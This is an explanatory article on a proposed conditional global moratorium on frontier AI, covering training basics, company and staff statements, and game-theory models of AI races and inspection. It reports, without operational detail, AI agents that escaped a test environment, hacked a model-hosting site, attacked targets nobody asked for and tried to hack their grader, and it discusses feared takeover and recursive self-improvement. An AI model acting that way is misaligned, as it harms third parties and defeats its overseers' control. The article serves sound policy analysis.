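# A global moratorium on frontier AI development conditional on every major developer complying

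## What is a conditional moratorium on frontier AI?

A conditional moratorium on frontier AI is an agreement to stop developing the most capable AI models, binding on each party only while the other named parties comply. The parties would be frontier developers, meaning organisations able to train models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The leaders are American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance among the Chinese laboratories trailing them. No such agreement exists, though campaigners have asked for a joint stop since 2023. The idea gained credibility in June 2026, when Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so.

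### How a frontier model is made

A model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text, code and images through the network. The network predicts each next fragment, or token, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold a good deal of what people have written down.

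Further training makes the resulting model usable. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a software bug, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. After training, the developer keeps the weights fixed and runs many copies of the model for customers and, increasingly, for its own researchers. Engineers call this stage inference.

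Anyone who has a model's weights can run and modify the model. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their best models. Developers of open-weight models put the weights online for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies afterward.

AI models are trained and run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), housed by the thousand in data centres. Solstice, a machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, will have 100,000 GPUs, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Such chips and the work they do are both usually called "compute", and the work is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with a trillion weights (10^12) trained on ten trillion tokens (10^13) needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If each chip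 in a machine the size of Solstice performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible round figure, the whole machine would perform 4 × 10^19 a second and finish the run in 1.5 million seconds, or about seventeen days. According to Goldstein, the world's AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022, so many more organisations will soon be able to attempt a run that only a handful can attempt now.

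### Four kinds of stop

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips ready and means to begin pre-training its next model on Monday.

In a unilateral pause, a developer holds off on frontier development regardless of what others do, a decision it can make quickly and without anyone's consent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges this but says that a pause by one laboratory changes who leads and accomplishes little else. OpenAI has tried a partial version. In July 2026, after its agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model. Within a week, the chips assigned to Astra-class training fell by 59.2%, and other models received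 about 85% of the chips Astra had lost.

An unconditional ban forbids Monday's run by law or treaty even if a rival cheats, and leaves the authorities to deal with the cheating. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes something close to this. Under its treaty, developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if someone could guarantee their safety, so the ban would be permanent if that proved impossible. One of its markers for "more powerful" is 10^25 FLOP, which the run worked out above would pass on its third day. PauseAI urges individual countries to act at once, but it wants every member of the United Nations to sign because it does not expect any country to give up a competitive advantage for long.

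Under a conditional moratorium, a developer pauses frontier AI development only for as long as every named rival does the same. It must also let outsiders check that its chips are not being used for prohibited work, and it must monitor its rivals' chips. If a rival starts training, the developer may start too. This makes the commitment much easier to accept than a unilateral pause, but also fragile, because one defection can end the moratorium for everyone.

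Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. A training run might start on schedule but halt at fixed points for safety tests, or start a few months late, when better monitoring is in place. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and also asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Pacing can be conditional too. Anthropic's statement covers both slowing and pausing, and people arguing in public often switch between the two without saying so.

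### The case for stopping now

The main reason supporters give for acting soon is that AI has begun to automate AI research. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work. The number and speed of human researchers now limit how fast models improve. Without that limit, progress would depend on compute. Each generation would arrive sooner, people would have less time to test it, and a fault in one generation may pass into the next. Anthropic describes the rare misbehaviour of today's models compounding in this way until people lose control of them. If that is right, a year of delay is worth more before recursive self-improvement begins than after, because people still do enough of the work to use the time.

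By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own systems, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure measures how much of the coding Claude does, and is weaker evidence of how much it contributes to research. Anthropic also reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, which it concedes almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

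OpenAI's November figures are more relevant. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed about 75% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

The most direct but shakiest estimate comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR offered an explicit guess that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps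 80% of the speed-up. It also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for that. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, the kind of task on which models do best, so the composite may overstate their abilities. The estimate still led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to revise their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think it likely that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI, provided nobody substantially slows down on purpose.

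### Doubts about slowing at all

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, called Anthropic's June statement a "bait and switch". In a passage Futurism quotes, he wrote that the company had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". METR's estimate, published five months later, weakens that objection but doesn't refute it. Others doubted Anthropic's motive. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only days before the statement. A halt would also have suited Anthropic because it was ahead at the time.

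Marcus distrusts the evidence and the messenger, but he does not oppose slowing down. That same month, Marcus (2026) wrote of a pause, "It is a choice," and added that tremendous harm would result if the frontier laboratories kept refusing.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and now heads the company AMI Labs, rejects the premise. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that the year's incidents with runaway agents were "totally preventable". In his view, the agents belonged in sandboxes, sealed test environments, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". NYU Courant (2026) summarises his view that large language models, the technology behind Claude and ChatGPT, are heading for a "dead end". Speaking in Seoul in October, he argued against slowing development because AI advances gradually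 in many fields, so no superhuman system will appear overnight. He added that, with proper safety standards, building AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun said in Seoul that outside mathematics and software, today's AI only repeats what people already know. This is hard to reconcile with his other remarks, because AI research is mostly mathematics and software. His point about sandboxes is stronger. If good engineering can fix the faults, that supports safety standards, or at most pacing, and a worldwide halt looks excessive. But the company with the leaky sandboxes was among the best funded in the field.

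The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system. It also thinks a pause would fail, because every government and every firm in the computer industry would have to join, each would have a strong incentive to defect, and nobody could enforce the terms on a large state. The group argues that a pause that did work would need "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. Better inspection methods would address the concern about cheating but add to the concern about surveillance.

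A moratorium would also delay the benefits of more advanced AI. OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper, to strengthen defences against cyberattack, and to help with alignment, the work of getting models to do what people intend. A stop would therefore delay some of the safety work that is supposed to justify it. The usual reply is that the world has hardly begun to absorb the models it has. The writer Robin Sloan repeats a point often made by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that existing models would keep businesses and researchers busy for decades. In security, for example, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks of use, and the main constraint became a shortage of people to fix them. On this view, a short stop would forgo only what the next model could do that present ones cannot. Any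 estimate of that loss, in medicines or anything else, is guesswork, but the loss grows with the length of the stop.

### The 2023 open letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed. The Decoder lists Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among them.

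The obvious worry was that other countries would catch up. The institute answered that the pause covered only the largest efforts and that six months was too short for anyone to close the gap. As a precedent, it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. Scientists in that field had halted their own experiments over possible hazards. The comparison is loose, because those scientists were mostly academics postponing experiments, while the institute was asking competing companies to suspend work on their main product.

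None of them did. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. By then Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI. Governments were more receptive. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, cited the letter when it pressed member states to act on AI ethics, and Britain hosted an AI safety summit that autumn. The institute's own review, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), also mentions that the European Union's draft AI law was strengthened. ChatGPT was less than four months old when the letter came out, so it is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway.

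The letter fell short of a conditional moratorium because no company promised to stop if the others did. It called on everyone to stop together, but each company could wait for the rest without breaking a promise.

### What an agreement has to settle

Anthropic writes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It also needs two more basic terms: who is bound, and exactly what they must stop doing. The 2023 letter was vague on most of these five. It addressed "all AI labs" without listing them, but a conditional moratorium needs a list because each party's duty depends on what the others do. If the list omits a capable developer, that developer can overtake the others while they pause, and if it includes too many, a minor party can end the moratorium by starting a single training run. The letter's description of what had to stop, training systems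 "more powerful than GPT-4", was also inadequate, since nobody can measure a model's power before training it. Later proposals therefore tend to use compute thresholds, and OpenAI's experience in August suggests that they also need to specify what developers may do with the idle chips.

The letter called for a pause that would start at once and last at least six months. An agreement could instead start when an agreed warning sign appears, such as AI doing some measured share of a laboratory's research. It could end when safety is proven, as PauseAI wants, though that proof may never come. The letter did not say who would judge compliance. PauseAI would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Under a conditional moratorium, that agency would have an unusual responsibility, because a finding that one developer had cheated would release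 all the others from the pause.

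## Who has offered to stop if the others stop?

No frontier developer has bound itself to stop if its rivals stop. Since June 2026 the leaders and staff of several have made statements that come close, and small differences in wording change what each speaker would have to do. An expectation is a company's forecast of its own behaviour, so a company that then behaves differently has made a mistake but has not broken a promise. A promise goes further because people can hold the speaker to it, though usually only by complaining. A commitment becomes binding when somebody else, such as a court, regulator or treaty partner, can force the speaker to keep it or penalise the speaker for breaking it.

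### Anthropic's statement of June 2026

The nearest thing to an offer is one sentence in *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June. Anthropic wrote "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its fellow frontier developers did the same "in a verifiable manner". The word "expect" makes this a forecast. The sentence also opens with the condition that someone has built systems that let developers confirm that others around the world have stopped or slowed, and that keep a bad actor from using the slowdown as cover to jump ahead. Those systems do not exist yet, so Anthropic could have gone on training without contradicting anything it had written, even if OpenAI, Google and every Chinese laboratory had announced a pause on 5 June.

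It is also unclear who would have to join. "Other developers at or near the frontier" could mean all of them or most of them. In the next paragraph, Anthropic writes that a meaningful pause needs "multiple well-resourced labs", in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, which could be fewer than all. The text does not settle whether Anthropic would stay paused while one capable laboratory in China kept training. Anthropic also does not define the frontier development that would stop, or say when it would choose a pause over a slowdown.

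In the passage, Anthropic firmly commits only to preparing for a pause. It wrote that its in-house institute will research the systems a credible pause would need and help build them. It also said it would bring together policymakers, researchers and other AI companies in the following months and publish the results.

The Straits Times headline *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) overstated Anthropic's position. The article reported only that the company had "suggested" a global pause. Anthropic had said that having "the option" to slow or pause would be good for the world, which is an argument for developing the means to do so and leaves open when to use them.

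### The staff statement of July 2026

Nearly eight weeks later, 1,171 employees of the frontier companies took up the same idea in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society might need to buy time, they argued, but every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the means to slow everyone together. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

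The statement asks only the government to act. It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as meant for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. No signatory promised to stop work, either alone or once enough colleagues had agreed to do the same.

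Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to IFP, a think tank. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* says that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters on Capitol Hill the day after publication that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed "the need to pace it" with White House officials.

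With so many executives on the list, signing probably carried little risk for an ordinary employee. The signatures are good evidence that people close to the work worry about its speed, but much weaker evidence that they would stop it. Some signatories went further in comments made in a personal capacity. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depended on coordination.

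Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, commented that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is among the prominent figures who have publicly supported the ability to slow down. This is a second-hand account, and supporting the ability to slow down is a weaker commitment than Anthropic's June forecast.

### Amodei's pacing plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) moved the discussion from pausing to pacing. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent it on alignment. He had thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so he compared studying them for alignment risks to studying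 human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and he regards them as a "gold mine" for researchers.

Two events that summer changed Amodei's mind. AI began to speed up its own development across the industry, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He describes the agents as a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring its work. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. He is extrapolating from one serious incident and several milder ones, but the fear explains why he wants to slow down now, before anyone has worked out how to verify a global agreement.

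His plan has three steps, each needing more parties than the one before:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that somebody independent can confirm it is keeping its commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei concedes that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support.
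3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei allows that the steps may happen out of order and that some may be much harder than others. He writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep building models, but would take enough time over each one to make it safe and let evaluators confirm that it is.

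The September plan requires less international agreement at the start than the June statement, under which nothing would happen until developers in several countries could check on one another. Anthropic acted alone on access for evaluators, and the democracies could begin slowing before China agreed to anything. Amodei can propose this order because he thinks the United States could keep its lead through a coordinated slowdown. A country that is ahead can give up some of its lead without being overtaken, but a long halt could use up all of it. The plan is weakest in its middle stage, when the slowing happens. The essay's only unconditional promise is to give evaluators access, and Anthropic could keep it in full while training as fast as ever.

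### The replies and the White House accord

Within two days, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably, and objected to letting a company that is winning the race set the race's speed. Neither reply was an offer to pause, since the plan they welcomed does not include a pause.

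A White House meeting on 29 September was a better test of what the companies would sign. President Trump gathered their leaders, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes its four recommendations. Each laboratory should have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and block cyberattacks, a dedicated team to run those controls, an external auditor to check that they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the team. Several of the companies already did some of this. The accord does not recommend slowing down, and no Chinese company signed it.

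Trump called the pact "morally binding", which in practice means voluntary. According to Basu's (2026) summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The pact mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The auditors the pact recommends could help check compliance with a later agreement. Five American frontier developers met seventeen days after Amodei's essay, but the text they agreed on left out the essay's main point.

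### A pause again, now with China named

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and this time he rejected a pause outright. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop".

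Read literally, those bracketed words go further than anything in the June statement. They contain nothing about rivals, verification or other countries. But the trigger is a change in Anthropic's own beliefs, and the essay's introduction gives no test for it. A company that has just gone public would also have strong reasons not to change its mind.

Most of the essay concerns law. Amodei proposes that American legislation require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits, both to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the frontier more generally. He wants states to be free to set stricter rules, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Such a statute, still only an outline, would be the first item in the sequence to bind anyone, and it would bind companies whether or not their foreign competitors followed the same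 rules. Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, which may be why Anthropic adopted some measures without waiting for Congress.

He also thinks one company's restraint can spread to others without an agreement. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, but admits that it works best for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

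Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting mechanism and agrees with Amodei on liability and on letting states go further, but he objects to the bargain as a whole. He argues that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, copying those practices does not make up for the extra speed. The recruiting mechanism also fits some kinds of restraint better than others, because a rival can match a published safety method without giving up much, while matching a delay means giving up time in the market.

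Six days later, Amodei seemed to reopen the question in a post on X. He wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". He described what he had in mind as a "truly global, verifiable pause" (The News International, *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). Beijing had responded by 8 December.

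He has called a pause both undesirable and worth trying for. Most likely, the November essay was objecting to a pause by the United States or the democracies alone, and he would welcome a worldwide one if anybody could get it. That fits his fear of authoritarian states building AI first. It fits less well with his point about the benefits, which a global pause would also delay. He may have decided that a remote possibility was worth an attempt.

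He instead expects the more realistic scenario that AsiaOne describes, in which the democracies adopt security measures and export controls that hold China back, and China restrains its own developers because advanced AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. AI development would slow without an agreement, since neither side's restraint would depend on the other's.

### The terms compared

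| Statement | Who must join | What would stop or slow | Proof demanded | Is the speaker bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June, Anthropic | Other developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | Frontier development, slowed or paused | Each developer can confirm that the others have stopped | No: an expectation |
| 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* | The US government and international partners | Nothing yet; the request is for tools | Left to the people who design the tools | No: a request |
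| 12 September, Amodei | Nobody at first, then companies in democracies, then other governments | The rate at which capabilities improve | Evaluators inside each company; checks between states | A promise, on evaluators only |
| 29 September, White House accord | The six companies that signed | Nothing | External auditors and board committees | "Morally", in Trump's word |
| 30 November, Amodei | Nobody for Anthropic's own measures; Congress for the rest | Anthropic's next training run, and early use of new models in research | None from rivals | A promise that Anthropic can revise |
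| 6 December, Amodei on X | The world, including China | AI development | A pause that others can verify | No: a recommendation |

Statements about broader pauses tend to bind their makers less. Anthropic has made promises only about steps that don't require anyone else to join, and has offered just a forecast and a recommendation about a pause that everyone would have to join. This is partly prudence, since no company can sensibly promise to obey an agreement that nobody has drafted. But a company could promise now to sign an agreement that met stated terms, and Anthropic has not published such terms. Anthropic also says any credible pause needs a trigger, a condition for lifting it and a judge, but its own offer includes none of these.

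The December wording makes clear that China must take part, which was ambiguous in the June text. It is still unclear whether that means the Chinese government or every laboratory in China able to train a frontier model. Amodei's post was also about what the American industry should do, so it does not clearly replace the company's forecast about itself.

### What the companies have done since

Every slowdown so far has been unilateral, and Anthropic's is the clearest example. It has delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, because its safety and security measures are not ready. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision, and reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic's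 next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work and quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial".

The delay may be long by the industry's standards, but he thinks alignment research needs one or two years, and the delay is only about a ninth of one year. Anthropic did not delay its plans to sell shares along with the model, and it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

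OpenAI's record is less clear. Its two-week halt in July and its August restrictions on Astra were responses to security problems, not to what rivals were doing. On the day its president signed the White House accord, the company presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Altman also said then that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the same time, so the delay did not mean going without money for new models. Google, Meta and xAI signed the same accord, which included no request for any of them to slow down.

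The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's other measure, a standing rule that it wait 14 days between finishing a new frontier model and using it to improve future ones. At today's pace the effect is small. If a generation takes six months to build, the wait adds about 8% to the cycle, and probably less because researchers can keep using the older model in the meantime. The rule would matter much more if AI research sped up dramatically. If a new model could produce its successor in two weeks, the wait would double the time between them. However fast research became, a series in which each model helped build the next could include at most about 26 models a year. The rule covers only Anthropic, which can shorten or lengthen the wait, though Amodei has said only that it could get longer.

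## Why make stopping depend on everyone else?

Developers attach the condition because the benefit of pausing depends on what their rivals do. A simple example from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, illustrates this. Suppose two frontier developers must each choose whether to pause or continue without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one developer's payoff in invented units that combine profit and safety. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

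| One developer's choice | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Continue (assurance game) | 3 | 2 |
| Continue (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |

In the assurance game, which is named for the assurance each developer needs that the other will pause, the best result is a joint pause. If the rival pauses with probability p, pausing is worth 4p on average and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is the better choice when p is above 2/3. A developer that sincerely wants to stop will therefore continue if it thinks its rival has a 60% chance of stopping.

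In the prisoner's dilemma, continuing alone yields 5 instead of 3. Continuing is then worth 2 + 3p on average, which is more than 4p whatever p is. More trust does not help, because even a developer certain that its rival will pause gets 5 by continuing and only 4 by pausing. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and get 2 each, though both would get 4 if they paused.

### Which game fits AI?

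Axios called the industry's position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", since everyone may be safer slowing together but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description also fits an assurance game. The games differ in what a developer would do if it knew that its rivals had stopped. If its leaders believed the next model might escape human control, they would stop too, because the disaster would also affect them, and this would be an assurance game. If they thought the danger was remote, or trusted their own engineers to manage it, they would see a chance to take the market while their rivals were stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

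*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the founding model of AI races, left little room for a pause. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When no team knows how capable anyone is, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative, where n is the number of teams and μ measures how much capability counts compared with skimping on safety. The teams' enmity, e, is 0 if they don't mind losing and 1 if they consider losing as bad as a disaster. With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% at full enmity and zero at half that level.

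At full enmity, the teams in that model consider losing as bad as a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be much worse than losing, even when the winner takes everything, which makes a pause possible. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost all economically relevant work. A state that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of losing control of what it built. Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure the technology is possible. Under the paper's formulas, they face a prisoner's dilemma if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good, and an assurance game if it is between 1.6 and about 8.9 times as bad. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

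If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time at equal effort, there is a range, from about 1.4 to 3.6, in which it pauses and the state behind races anyway. The follower is therefore likely to be harder to persuade. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control consists mostly of letters, polls and summits from 2023 and 2024. The thresholds don't depend on that evidence, since they are only what a government would have to believe before a pause served its interests.

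Companies that care only about profit face a similar pattern. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable AI system is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, only racing is stable, and both firms earn more that way, so they have nothing to bargain over. At moderate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the assurance game, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. At high risk, mutual racing is unstable because the leader gains by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never slows. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so any concern for the public would make pacing easier. Nobody has measured the risk well enough to say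 which case the industry is in, and industry leaders disagree about it.

### What inspection changes

A developer that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma needs a penalty for cheating. Suppose its rival detects cheating with probability d and then resumes its own development, so that both are continuing. The cheater gets 2 if caught and 5 if not, an average of 5 − 3d. Complying yields 4, so it is the better choice when d exceeds 1/3. Detection can deter cheating even if it often fails, because a cheater who is caught ends up two points worse off than by complying, and one who isn't ends up only one point better off.

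Inspection also protects an honest developer, which can resume when it catches its rival cheating and get 2 instead of 0. The developer should then comply if it thinks the probability that its rival will comply is above 2(1 − d)/(1 + d). When d is 1/2, this threshold is 2/3, the same as in the assurance game. When d is 0.8, it is only 22%. In effect, inspection turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but two developers that each expect the other to cheat will still both cheat.

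The small game simplifies by assuming that monitoring is free, that both players know the payoffs, and that they choose only once. It also assumes that a cheater gains nothing before its rival detects the cheating, and that the rival can always catch up. Finally, it assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest party. If they did so one time in ten, and the accusation restarted the race, the required d would rise from 33% to 40%.

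Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, relaxes some of these assumptions for two rival countries. Monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than the agreement is worth to that country. In an example where the payoffs are 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout and 1.0 for an open race, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheats anyway would still go undetected 68% of the time, so this level of monitoring would offer little reassurance if the other side's leaders valued winning more than these payoffs reflect.

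The agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. At the start of the pause in Gan's model, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to overtake a halted leader, because most of its progress comes from picking up the leader's methods and there is less to pick up as the gap closes. But both countries keep accumulating chips during the pause. After two years, secretly overtaking the leader would take 5.7 months, which leaves the other side less time to notice and respond. Cooperation can last until about month 19, or month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These dates mean little, since Gan invented the payoffs and took the six and twelve months from a published scenario, but the time to respond would shrink in any pause that lets chips accumulate.

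Secrecy inside a company also makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see a new model only when its developer releases it. The longer the delay before release, the bigger the lead a cheating developer can build before anyone reacts. At middling risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Amodei's proposed first step, putting evaluators inside the company, would shorten the delay before rivals find out.

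Armstrong and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that information makes races more dangerous. In their model, with two teams at full enmity and μ = 1, letting each team see both teams' capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. But the teams choose only once and cannot make or enforce an agreement, so the result applies to unrestrained races. Knowing what rivals are doing helps developers sustain a pause, though inspectors would inevitably learn something about rivals' capabilities too.

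### Why "all" is so demanding

The condition gets much harder to satisfy with more than two developers. If there are nine, and each is 95% likely to comply, the chance that the other eight all comply is 0.95 to the eighth power, or 0.66, just short of the 2/3 that the assurance game requires. With only eight developers, the chance that the other seven all comply is 0.70, so pausing is the better choice. Adding a ninth developer that is 95% likely to comply is therefore enough to stop the other eight from pausing. With twenty others, each would have to be 98% likely to comply.

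This calculation assumes that the developers decide independently, which they would not if a law bound several of them at once. If one American law and one Chinese law covered all nine, and each had a 95% chance of holding, the chance of both holding would be about 90%. That is a strong practical argument for involving governments. The calculation also assumes that one defection is as bad as eight, which is reasonable if the defector is at the frontier but much too harsh if it is two years behind.

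Having more teams also makes the race more dangerous. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. This doesn't hold when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar effect among companies competing for a commercial prize, with a 53% chance of catastrophe for two laboratories, 75% for three and 81% for four or five. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" forecast. A laboratory that speeds up gets all the benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger it adds. With three laboratories, each acting alone would accept a month's delay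 only if it reduced risk by 33 times as much as the three would require if they decided together. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the multiple falls to about seven.

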